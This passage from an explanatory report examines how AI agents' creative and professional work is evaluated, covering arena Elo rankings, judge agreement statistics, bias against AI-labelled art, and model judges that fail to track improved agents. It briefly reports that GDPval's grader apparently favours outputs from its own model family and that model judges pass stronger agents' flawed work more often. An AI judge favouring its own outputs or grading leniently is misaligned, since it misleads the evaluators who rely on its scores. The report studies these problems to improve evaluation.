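(The arena order follows the paper's leaderboard. Its chart of ranks across benchmarks puts OpenAI's Operator third and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 fourth, so little should rest on the order of those two.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat both UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator in the arena, but it trailed UI-TARS-1.5 on all three fixed benchmarks and Operator on both web benchmarks. The arena gaps are modest, though. A 48-point lead over UI-TARS-1.5 means winning about 57% of the time.

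CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call other software as well as click, fell further. Its reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was a record, but it came fifth of the 12 in the arena, with an Elo score of 1,043. Users marked 41.8% of its results as correct. Its exact rank is uncertain because it had only 110 votes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals to two main causes. The first is that people's requests were more varied and often vaguer than the tasks in fixed benchmarks. An AI model sorted 1,000 of the arena's tasks, with human checks, and only 20.7% resembled OSWorld's. When scored on those tasks alone, UI-TARS-1.5 did better, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in first place. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of tasks changes the ranking.

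The second cause is that users watched the whole run, whereas a script usually checks only the final state. In a review of 100 cases, the researchers found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made useful progress or recovered from mistakes. Correctness was still the best predictor of votes, and when both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents won more often when they asked the user one or two questions than when they asked none or many. This is only a correlation, and stronger agents may be better at knowing when to ask.

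The researchers give a more specific explanation for CoAct-1, which did well on technical tasks but often ran code when clicking would have worked better. The resulting errors did not appear in the replay, so users could see that the task had failed but not why.

These results apply only loosely to professional creative work. Content creation made up 31.1% of the tasks, but this category includes spreadsheets, documents and presentations as well as image editing. Only about 5.5% of the chosen starting set-ups were for GIMP or Windows Paint. The 50-step limit may matter too. When the researchers cut 100 pairs of runs to their first 15 steps and collected new votes, the new ranking matched the original only moderately, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be an identical order).

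The arena also has no human work in its pool, so its Elo scores do not show whether an agent meets a professional standard. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first even though users marked only 52% of its results as correct. Its score of 1,167 does not mean it outperforms the professionals who score 1,000 on the Remote Labor Index, because the two scales have different starting points. Adding 500 to every arena score would leave the predictions unchanged. If all 12 agents designed logos that no dentist would buy, one of them would still rank first. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by including professionals' work in its comparisons.

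### When one strength is too few

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has a single strength that stays the same across judges and briefs. This assumption can fail for creative work even when every judge is careful and consistent.

Suppose the dentist has to choose between three logos, based on a sun, a tooth and some lettering, and asks a designer and a printer to rank them too. The dentist cares most about warmth and ranks them sun, tooth, lettering. The designer cares about originality and ranks them tooth, lettering, sun. The printer wants clean shapes and ranks them lettering, sun, tooth. The sun then beats the tooth, the tooth beats the lettering, and the lettering beats the sun, each by two votes to one.

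No ranking fits these results. The model would give all three logos the same score and predict a 50% chance in every pairing, although one logo won each pairing two to one. The judges had clear preferences for different reasons, but the equal scores suggest that they had no strong preferences. Replacing the printer with a second dentist who shares the first one's taste would put the sun at the top, even though the logos stayed the same.

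The mix of briefs has a similar effect. Suppose one agent beats another on 80% of logo briefs but only 30% of animation briefs. If 70% of the benchmark's briefs are for logos and the rest are for animations, the first agent wins 65% of comparisons and leads by about 108 Elo points. With the proportions reversed, it wins 45% and trails by about 35. A client who needs an animation could not learn from either score that the second agent is the better choice.

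Confidence intervals do not reveal this kind of problem. Both benchmarks calculate theirs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the existing data and refitting the scores. Mazeika and colleagues resample projects, and the arena's researchers resample votes. Both methods estimate how much the scores would vary with another sample of the same kind, but an average can have a narrow interval and still describe no particular type of work well.

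Separate scores for each type of brief would help, and the arena has them for broad categories of tasks, but they require many more comparisons. The Remote Labor Index typically compared two agents on 25 projects, or about one for each of its 23 categories.

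## How far judges agree, and what sways them

The Bradley–Terry formula turns even careless votes into scores. Psychologists who study creativity had to decide whether to trust judges' votes long before AI agents existed, because they could not agree on a definition of creativity that suited every kind of work. In 1982, Teresa Amabile proposed doing without a definition. Under her consensual assessment technique, a work is creative to the extent that judges who know the field, such as poets for poems, independently call it creative.

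Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, list the main rules:

- Judges need experience in the field.
- They work alone and use their own sense of what is creative, without training or discussion.
- They rate each work against the others in the sample, not against the best work in the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
- The first time researchers use the technique in a new field, judges also rate qualities such as technical execution, to check that creativity is something separate.

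Researchers usually report agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the panel's average rating is. A perfectly reliable average would score 1, and 0.7 is the usual minimum. When Amabile had judges rate children's collages, alpha was 0.88 for art teachers and 0.73 for psychologists.

Alpha describes the panel, though, and not the individual judge. If $r$ is the average correlation between two judges' ratings and $k$ is the number of judges, then

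$$\alpha = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

so a large enough panel gets a high alpha even if its members barely agree. Cseh and Jeffries cite a 2008 study by Kaufman, Baer and colleagues in which 106 college students rated over 200 poems with an alpha of 0.94, while ten expert poets managed only 0.83. With the student panel cut to ten, its alpha dropped to 0.53.

In *A CAT with caveats*, Jeffries (2015) tried the technique on graphic design. Sixteen professional designers rated 30 pieces of student lettering and 30 pairs of images. For each task, half the designers got the usual instructions, and the other half were told to ignore technical execution and aesthetic appeal. The last column of this table uses the formula to estimate the reliability of an individual judge from alpha.

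| Judges and work | Number of judges | Alpha | Correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, poems | 106 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Students, poems | 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Poets, poems | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Designers, lettering, usual instructions | 8 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Designers, lettering, creativity only | 8 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Designers, images, usual instructions | 8 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Designers, images, creativity only | 8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

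All four panels of designers count as reliable, although any two designers agreed only loosely. Three judges with a correlation of 0.33 between them would have an alpha of about 0.6, and a panel would need five to pass 0.7. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both use three judges for each piece of work. Judges probably agree more easily on whether a client would accept a floor plan than on how creative a piece of lettering is, but three is a small panel for anything that depends on taste.

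Agreement also depends on how much the works differ. In Jeffries's pilot studies, alpha was only 0.56 for T-shirt designs that came mostly from beginners and 0.69 for lettering from accomplished designers' websites. For the main study, Jeffries picked student work that covered the whole range of marks. Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017) mixed work by complete novices with work by designers with up to 35 years' experience, and alpha rose to 0.92. They also reminded judges out loud to rate only creativity, so the wider range may not explain all of the rise. Judges will therefore find it easy to agree while agents produce shapeless drawings, and harder once the work gets close to a professional's.

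### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's deliverable passed. Nearly all the deliverables failed, so judges could agree about this often by chance. Two judges who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would both fail a deliverable $0.97^2 = 94.1\%$ of the time and both pass it 0.1% of the time, so they would agree on 94.2% of deliverables.

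Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. The result for the Remote Labor Index depends heavily on how often individual judges gave a pass, which the paper does not report:

| Share of deliverables each judge passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa if judges agree 94.4% of the time |
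|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

At least 2.8% of the votes must have been passes, because the disagreement rate was 5.6% and two judges who disagree cast one pass between them. The final automation rates of the seven agent set-ups averaged only 1.6%, so majority voting and the audit of successes must have removed many of those passes.

All of this assumes that 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of judges, but Mazeika and colleagues give no formula for it. If it is instead the share of deliverables on which all three judges agreed, then pairs agreed 96.3% of the time, and with a 3% pass rate kappa would be 0.36 instead of 0.04. Mazeika and colleagues also got this figure after revising the instructions and checking the judges' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Revising unclear instructions is sensible,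 but it departs from Amabile's rule against training, and judges who have learned the same standard will agree more even if the standard is poor.

Most of the agents' work in 2025 had glaring faults, and the judges were very likely right to reject it, so a kappa near zero would not mean that they were guessing. But the 94.4% is mainly agreement about failures, and we can infer little from it about whether judges could agree on which few deliverables deserved to pass.

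Two of the paper's authors judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found no case where the judges had wrongly rejected the agent's work. But with a sample that small, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's automation rate at the time.

The same 94.4% raw agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliability today. At Claude Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3%, two judges would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so the kappa would be 0.88. But judges may no longer agree that often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and longer viewing times to counter this.

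### When judges compare two agents

Judges agreed much less often when they compared two agents' deliverables. They could prefer either one or call them equal, and they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. In 5.9% of cases they preferred different deliverables, and in the remaining 37.2% one judge had a preference while the other called them equal.

Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% agreement rate with a chance level of 33%, which assumes that judges use all three answers equally often. Random answers would then conflict directly 22% of the time, compared with the 5.9% observed. If judges called 60% of comparisons equal and split the rest evenly between the two agents, however, chance agreement would be 44% and chance conflict only 8%. The judges probably did share a sense of which agent was ahead, but how far they beat chance depends on how often they declared ties.

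GDPval's graders look more consistent, with 70.8% agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues use a more generous formula. They score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over pairs of grades. A tie and a win therefore count as half an agreement. By this formula, the agent comparisons on the Remote Labor Index would score 56.9% plus half of 37.2%, or 75.5%, which is higher than GDPval. Random answers spread evenly over the three options would score 56%.

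Another test indicates how firm GDPval's verdicts are. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts in the same occupation how bad the model's work was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. In about 29%, the expert rated it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

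This inconsistency biases win rates as well as making them less precise. Suppose there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the wrong deliverable 18% of the time. Two graders then agree about 70% of the time, which is close to the agreement rate on GDPval. An agent whose work is truly better on 20% of tasks will win $0.2 \times 0.82 + 0.8 \times 0.18$, or 31%, of individual grades. Random errors move win rates towards 50%, which raises them for weak agents and lowers them for strong ones. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would reduce the 31% to 25%.

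The calculation assumes that one deliverable really is better and that a grader who disagrees is wrong, which is debatable for a logo.

### Professionals who disagree about design

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between professionals about creative work reflects taste rather than error. They recruited 28 judges through Contra, a network of independent creative professionals. The work covers five domains (landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos) and three stages: ideation, where designers look for a promising direction; mockup, where they develop it; and refinement, where they make small corrections to nearly finished work.

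For each prompt, four AI models produced one output each. A judge saw the outputs in pairs, without the models' names and in random positions, and picked a favourite from each of the six possible pairs. The judge then rated every output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. The paper counts roughly 15,000 judgements, including 5,940 pairwise choices and 3,675 written comments. (Its released data files contain only 3,174 pairwise choices, which is closer to what five judges per domain and 93 prompts would produce.)

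Like Computer Agent Arena, the benchmark contains no human work, so it ranks the models only against each other.

Hopkins and colleagues measure agreement at each stage with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all judges rank the outputs identically. Random rankings sometimes coincide, so with five judges they still give an average $W$ of 0.2. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is easier to interpret, and with $m$ judges it equals $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$. The table assumes five judges, as in the described design.

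| Domain and measure | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, $W$ | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Advertising images, correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages, $W$ | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| Landing pages, correlation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Judges of advertising images agreed more as the work neared completion, perhaps because they paid more attention to typography, where flaws such as illegible lettering are easy to agree on. Mentions of typography in their comments rose from 3% in ideation to about 34% in refinement. Judges of landing pages agreed less as the work progressed. By refinement, all four models produced pages that worked, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

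The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, for each model at each stage. Of the 60 values, 22 are below 0.1, and 12 of those are negative. Only one is above 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The values may be low because each covers only one model's outputs, which may differ little in quality. In landing-page ideation, all four alphas are between −0.06 and 0.08, although $W$ is at its highest for that domain. The judges could agree moderately on which model did best for a prompt without agreeing on which prompts that model handled best.

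### Does the best model change from stage to stage?

Hopkins and colleagues write that no model led all three stages in any domain, but whether this is true depends on which of their figures one uses. The main results table lists "pairwise win rates" that add up to 100% across the four models. Pairwise win rates for four models would add up to 200%, so these are probably shares of first places. The win rates in the appendix charts do add up to about 200%.

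| Domain and measure | Ideation leader | Mockup leader | Refinement leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, first places | GPT Image 1.5 (33%) | GPT Image 1.5 (40%) | Seedream 4.5 (37%) |
| Advertising images, win rate | GPT Image 1.5 (58%) | GPT Image 1.5 (66%) | GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 4.5 (58% each) |
| Brand images, first places | Gemini 3 Image (38%) | Gemini 3 Image (50%) | Gemini 3 Image (42%) |
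| Brand images, win rate | GPT Image 1.5 (63%) | Gemini 3 Image (63%) | Gemini 3 Image (66%) |

Throughout, Gemini 3 Image had the most first places for brand images, and GPT Image 1.5 had the highest or joint-highest win rate for advertising images.

The changes in the other domains were larger. In product videos, Veo 3.1 took 42% of first places in ideation but 8% in refinement, where judges complained that it added new elements when the prompt asked for a small edit. In desktop apps, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 60% to 17%. But in the mockup and refinement stages of desktop apps, landing pages and videos, the models' ratings did not differ significantly, so their order at those stages could be partly due to chance. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample each prompt several times. The complaints about Veo 3.1 make it plausible that different models suit different stages,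 but the data are too limited to show which.

### Taste or error?

A judge's rating of a logo has several ingredients. For judge $j$ rating work $i$ on occasion $t$,

$$x_{ijt} = q_i + s_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality that all judges see in the work, $s_j$ is how generous the judge is in general, $g_{ij}$ is the judge's particular liking for this work, and $e_{ijt}$ is error, such as a lapse of attention. Taste is $g_{ij}$. If every judge rates every work once, the data contain only the sum of taste and error, and no statistical method can separate them without further assumptions.

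Showing some judges the same work again, ideally after they have forgotten their first answer, helps reveal whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because their own choices vary. Suppose two designers agree on 60% of pairs. If each makes the same choice 95% of the time when shown a pair again, their tastes are stable but different. If each repeats the choice only 65% of the time, most of the disagreement is noise. The design that Hopkins and colleagues describe has no such repeats.

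The evidence offered for differences in taste comes mainly from the judges' comments. One judge called a jewellery advertisement "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked heavy and cheap. These are recognisable differences in taste, but a judge who had chosen almost at random could also find a reason afterwards.

The existing data would allow a weaker test, of whether each judge's choices are consistent with one another. Each judge compared all six pairs of four outputs, and a judge with a settled order of preference never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, only 24 contain no such loop, so a judge who chose at random would contradict themselves on 62.5% of prompts on average. If real judges rarely did, they were not purely guessing, although their consistency may have come from remembering choices they had made a few minutes earlier.

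Some disagreement comes from judges understanding the question differently, not from taste or error. In Jeffries's study, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.73 to 0.82 for lettering and from 0.75 to 0.80 for images when designers were told to disregard technical execution. The gains could be due to chance, since each group had only eight designers, but without that instruction some designers may have been judging the idea and others the execution.

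How an evaluator should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. Adding judges averages out errors, and clearer instructions reduce misunderstandings. If judges disagree because their tastes differ, adding more only gives a more precise average of those tastes. The dentist would learn more from the separate verdicts of judges who share the dentist's taste.

### Telling judges that a machine made it

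Judges on the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the professional's. Experiments on art suggest that this knowledge alone can lower their opinion of the AI's work. *Neural correlates of evaluative bias against artificial intelligence* reports two preregistered studies, with 125 participants in total, in which people rated identical paintings lower when the label named an AI rather than a human as the maker.

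*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on what people perceived in a work (six studies) and on their emotional response and valuation (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgements that draw on knowledge and meaning (26 studies). Conventionally, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. The effect varied with the viewer's age and the style of art, and the studies differed enough for De Rooij to doubt that the bias appears everywhere. De Rooij told PsyPost (*Bias against AI art is so deep*) that the bias also seemed particularly strong in online studies and needs testing in galleries and museums.

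A trained judge with a brief differs from people looking at paintings, because the judge has to check things like whether a video is the right length. The bias probably matters less for such checks than for deciding whether a logo feels warm.

Even a small bias can matter when many deliverables are close to acceptable. Suppose the judged quality of an agent's deliverables follows a bell curve, and the label lowers it by a fifth of a standard deviation for each deliverable. Without the label, an automation rate of 2.5% would have been 3.9%, or about three more projects out of 240, and a rate of 41.3% would have been 49%, or about 19 more.

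The training for Remote Labor Index judges may sway them both for and against the agent. They learn not to penalise an agent for minor flaws or omissions that the professional's work shares, so the agent isn't held to an unfairly high standard. They also get a list of faults common in AI-generated work, such as nonsensical text in images and details that change from one file to the next. The list helps them find real defects, but they have no matching list for human work.

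Evaluators could measure the bias by mixing in some professionals' deliverables under the agent's label. If judges rejected these more often than the same files under a neutral label, the difference would be the label's effect.

### Experts, ordinary readers and a recognisable style

Removing the label doesn't help if judges can recognise AI work by its style, as GDPval's graders sometimes could. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) has the best evidence on how much this matters, but it covers fiction and literary non-fiction, not design.

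In one study, writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without labels and in random order. They chose which was closer to the imitated author's style and which was better written. The readers, 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public, made 10,920 judgements in all.

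The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. Readers compared the results with the human passages in the same way.

| Readers and question | AI win rate, instructions only | AI win rate, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General, style | 51% | 80% |
| General, quality | 57% | 70% |

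(The paper gives the fine-tuned win rates directly. The others come from its odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts preferred the human writing about 2.8 times as often, and not eight times as often, as it might seem.)

With instructions only, experts preferred the trained writers' work to the AI's by a wide margin, while the public preferred the AI's by a small one. An evaluator using the same passages would therefore have reached a different conclusion about quality depending on which group they recruited.

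The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, with a kappa for quality of 0.41 against 0.08. The general readers' 57% is a fairly precise average because there were so many of them, but one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, even though they preferred the AI passage only 58% of the time. A win rate near 50% can therefore come from judges who largely agree on which comparisons the AI won and which it lost.

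Experts don't always differ this much from novices. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed with each other no more than three novices did, and another in which novices ranked films much as critics did but gave higher marks. In Jeffries's lettering pilot, less experienced judges agreed with each other more than the experts did, but ranked the work differently from the experts. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel has the right standard. Designers can better judge whether the dentist's logo will print cleanly, but the logo has to attract parents and children.

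Detectable style seems to explain part of the experts' dislike of the AI passages. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the instruction-only passages, the odds that an expert would choose a passage for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 from the lowest detection score to the highest. General readers did not penalize passages with higher detection scores.

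Experts may have recognised the machine-written passages and marked them down for that reason, which would be the same bias that labels produce. Or they may have disliked the writing for good reasons, and the detection software may have picked up the same weaknesses. Clichés are one such weakness, but Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, chiefly clichés, account for only 16.4% of the link between detection and preference. The experiment can't show how much of the rest is prejudice. The expert readers were also writers in the study, so they had some reason to favour human work, although they never judged their own. Their preference for the fine-tuned passages is more convincing as a result.

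Evaluators could help check whether blinding worked by asking judges, after their verdict, to guess whether a person or an agent made each piece. If agents lost mainly when judges guessed correctly, the blinding probably failed, although poor work is also easier to identify as a machine's. Evaluators could standardise incidental details such as file names and punctuation, but they can't remove a logo's style without changing the design being judged.

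### File formats and viewing time

In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate for every type of file delivered except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The comparison between file types is not controlled, because plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different work from slide tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also ran Claude through its ordinary app, to include a new feature for creating files, while the OpenAI models used a different set of tools, so some of Claude's advantage may come from the software around the model.

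A separate experiment shows more directly that appearance affects the verdict. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Researchers then instructed the model to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Better formatting may not account for the whole gain, because the model was also instructed to check that its work was correct and complete.

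Graders are right to object to black squares in an agent's work, but the objection is less fair when the viewing software causes the fault. The Remote Labor Index's web viewer has only limited support for complex layer effects in Photoshop files, so a judge could see a flaw that the client would not. Agents receive a list of supported formats before they start, which reduces this risk. Judges could also open any doubtful file in the program that made it.

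The time judges spend viewing work probably matters more as agents improve, because any fault a judge misses in polished work counts in the agent's favour. Judges on the Remote Labor Index spend 11.4 minutes on average deciding whether a deliverable passes and 17.4 minutes comparing two agents. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a task.

Evaluators could find out how much a short look misses by giving some judges more time with the same deliverables and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, evaluators could save time by giving the long inspection only to work that has passed the short one. Three judges spending 109 minutes each on every success would need about 33 hours for Manus's six and about 540 hours for Fable 5.2's 99.

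## Replacing human judges with AI models

Mazeika and colleagues report that three people each spend an average of 11.4 minutes judging every deliverable on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval costs more. Patwardhan and colleagues value one expert's review at $86, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000, or somewhat less if graders speed up once they know a task. An evaluator who wants to score every new model, and several versions of each, will soon run out of money or people. A model judge, which is an AI model that replaces the human judge, is faster and cheaper.

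### What a model judge receives and returns

*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses model judges to score agents that design app screens in Figma, an interface design program. A judge receives the brief, a screenshot of every screen, a summary of the file's layers and a 22-item rubric. It first decides whether the design is too broken to build on. If it is, the total score is 0. The judge then scores every item with a whole number from 0 to 2 or 3 and gives a written reason that points to something on a particular screen. Three different models score every design three times each, and the final score is the average.

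The instructions tell the judge to give full marks on an item if it has enough evidence and finds no concrete problem. This discourages vague complaints, but it also means any fault the judge overlooks raises the score.

Other judges have simpler jobs, such as GDPval's, which picks the better of two deliverables. Sun and colleagues use scripts instead of model judges where they can, partly because a new release of the judge model could change the agents' ranking, and partly because "does this look right?" is too vague a question to distinguish nearly correct work from correct work. They have no script for rendered scenes and music, so they ask a model narrow questions, such as whether a screenshot shows a music program with at least one track containing clips. A model can probably answer that reliably, but the answer doesn't show whether the music is good.

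If a model judge returns a numerical score, evaluators need a threshold to turn its scores into a pass rate. They can take deliverables that people have already judged and choose the threshold at which the model passes the same share as people did. This matches the number of passing deliverables but doesn't ensure that they are the ones people accepted. If people accepted only logos 1 and 2 out of 60, a judge that passed only logos 8 and 31 would still look perfectly calibrated.

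### A judge that worked on old agents and failed on new ones

The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index and published the results in July 2026. The judge is an agent that opens the professional's deliverable and the AI's in real applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center set one threshold for all projects, using work by Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max, then applied the same judge to two newer agents. The project counts in this table are derived from the percentages.

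| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90. But people's acceptance rates for the four earlier agents were all between 2.5% and 4.2%, so much of that agreement comes from placing two clearly better agents above four similar ones.

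The AI judge got the sizes of the differences between agents wrong. People accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge rated the two almost equal. Opus 4.8's acceptance rate was about 2.5 times that of the earlier agents according to people, but about six times according to the judge. The judge overstated this gap by a similar amount at other reasonable thresholds.

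### Why the calibration did not carry over

Let $p$ be the share of deliverables that people accept, $t$ the share of acceptable work that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of unacceptable work that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate is then

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If $t$ and $f$ were the same for every agent, a rise in $p$ from 3.3% to 6.25% would raise $q$ by $(t - f)$ times that difference, which can't be more than the difference itself. A judge that matched people on the old agents would therefore give GPT-5.5 at most 6.25%. A judge with stable errors understates progress, so a score of 17.9% means that the errors changed.

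Based on the published figures, the judge was at least three times as likely to pass bad work from GPT-5.5 as from the earlier agents. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so it passed at least 28 of the 225 projects that people rejected, which makes $f$ at least 12.4%. For the earlier agents, $f$ was at most about 3.4%, even if every one of the judge's passes was wrong.

The most likely reason is that the quality of the failed work has improved. In 2025, many failures were corrupted files or videos that stopped after eight seconds, and a threshold that rejects those may not reject a ring with slightly crude prongs. The Center's own explanation is that judging a project requires skill with professional software, which agents lack, so the judge shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. To catch GPT-5.5's image-generated bathroom, for example, the judge has to open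 the 3D model.

The new agents' working method may have added to the problem, though the Center did not test this. An AI critic had already reviewed their drafts, and such a review removes only the faults that a model can detect. A model judge may therefore find it unusually hard to detect the faults that remain in the finished work.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a similar pattern in programming, where running tests shows which work has failed. Three model judges read fixes that 35 coding agents had proposed for 250 real software problems, without running the code. On the same problems, all three judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. This is only a correlation across existing agents, but a strong one.

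An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can try to correct for them by solving the formula above for $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version that lets error rates differ between groups of outputs. But using error rates from earlier agents can make the estimate worse. Suppose the Center's judge had passed 60% of the earlier agents' acceptable work and 1.4% of the rest, which would give the observed 3.3%. Correcting GPT-5.5's 17.9% with those rates gives 28%, which is further from the true 6.25%.

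This also happened when Li compared successive versions of the same agent. The judges' estimate of the improvement was off by 3.8 points on average, and by 19.5 points after correction with the older version's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one calibration between two models can even reverse which one appears better. Dividing by the observed overshoot is no more reliable. GPT-5.5's rate was 2.9 times too high, but the same factor can't apply to Claude Fable 5.2, because 2.9 times its 41.3% is more than 100%.

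### Edits at the wrong strength

Evaluators can also test a judge directly by giving it work with a known fault. Yang and colleagues did this before building *GoldiBench*, which scores photo and graphics edits by their distance from a target image. They gave five open models the judging instructions from PSBench, the Photoshop benchmark. For each of 60 tasks, they prepared the correct result and versions with the edit at half and triple strength.

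The judges passed 84% of the correct results, 55% of the half-strength ones and 58% of the triple-strength ones. In one case, the task was only to flip the image vertically, and the triple-strength version passed in 13 of 15 judgements even though its colours were ruined.

PSBench's judge is not given the correct result, so it has to estimate how strong the edit should be. When Yang and colleagues gave two of the models the correct result, the pass rate fell to 22% for edits at half strength and 20% for edits at triple strength. A simple limit on colour distance passed 18% and 5% of these edits, respectively. GLM-5.3 still passed about 35% of the wrong-strength edits, while Qwen3.5 passed about 7%.

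In a later test, four models and one human rater saw the starting image, the target and an edit, and judged whether the edit achieved the target's effect. The correct answer was known in advance for 348 of these edits. An edit counted as correct if its strength was 90–110% of the right level, and as wrong if its strength was 50% or 150% of that level or it left out a step. The table combines the paper's separate figures for each kind of edit.

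| Judge | Correct edits passed | Wrong edits passed | Verdicts that were right | Overall pass rate (46% would be right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 75% | 59% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 51% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 | 99% | 24% | 86% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 25% | 86% | 59% |
| Human rater | 79% | 20% | 80% | 47% |

GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes than the human rater when judging edits, but they overestimated the pass rate by 12 or 13 points, while the human rater's estimate was almost exactly right. The human rater wrongly accepted some edits and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes cancelled out. The models almost never rejected a correct edit, so nearly all their mistakes raised the pass rate. A model can therefore judge individual edits more accurately than a person and still give a worse estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

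The human figures come from a single rater, and the cancellation depends on the mix of correct and wrong edits. The two commercial models were also much better than the open models at rejecting clear failures. They accepted 1–6% of agents' edits that were far from the target, compared with 11–43% for the open models and 2% for the human rater.

All these judges had a target to compare the work with. For the dentist's logo, they would have only the professional's version, and the agent may make a good logo that looks nothing like it.

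### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that compares a model's deliverable with a human professional's. The grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random answers would score about 56% by this measure, so the grader beat chance by about 10 points, roughly two-thirds of the experts' 15-point margin.

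The grader could also agree with the experts more often than the 70.8% of the time they agree with each other. If each expert is wrong 18% of the time, which would fit that figure, a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 82% of comparisons.

The grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts and struggles with sounds other than speech. The last two limits would matter when grading a logo or a soundtrack. OpenAI recommends human comparison and does not consider the grader "a full substitute for industry expert graders".

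### Design judges in late 2026

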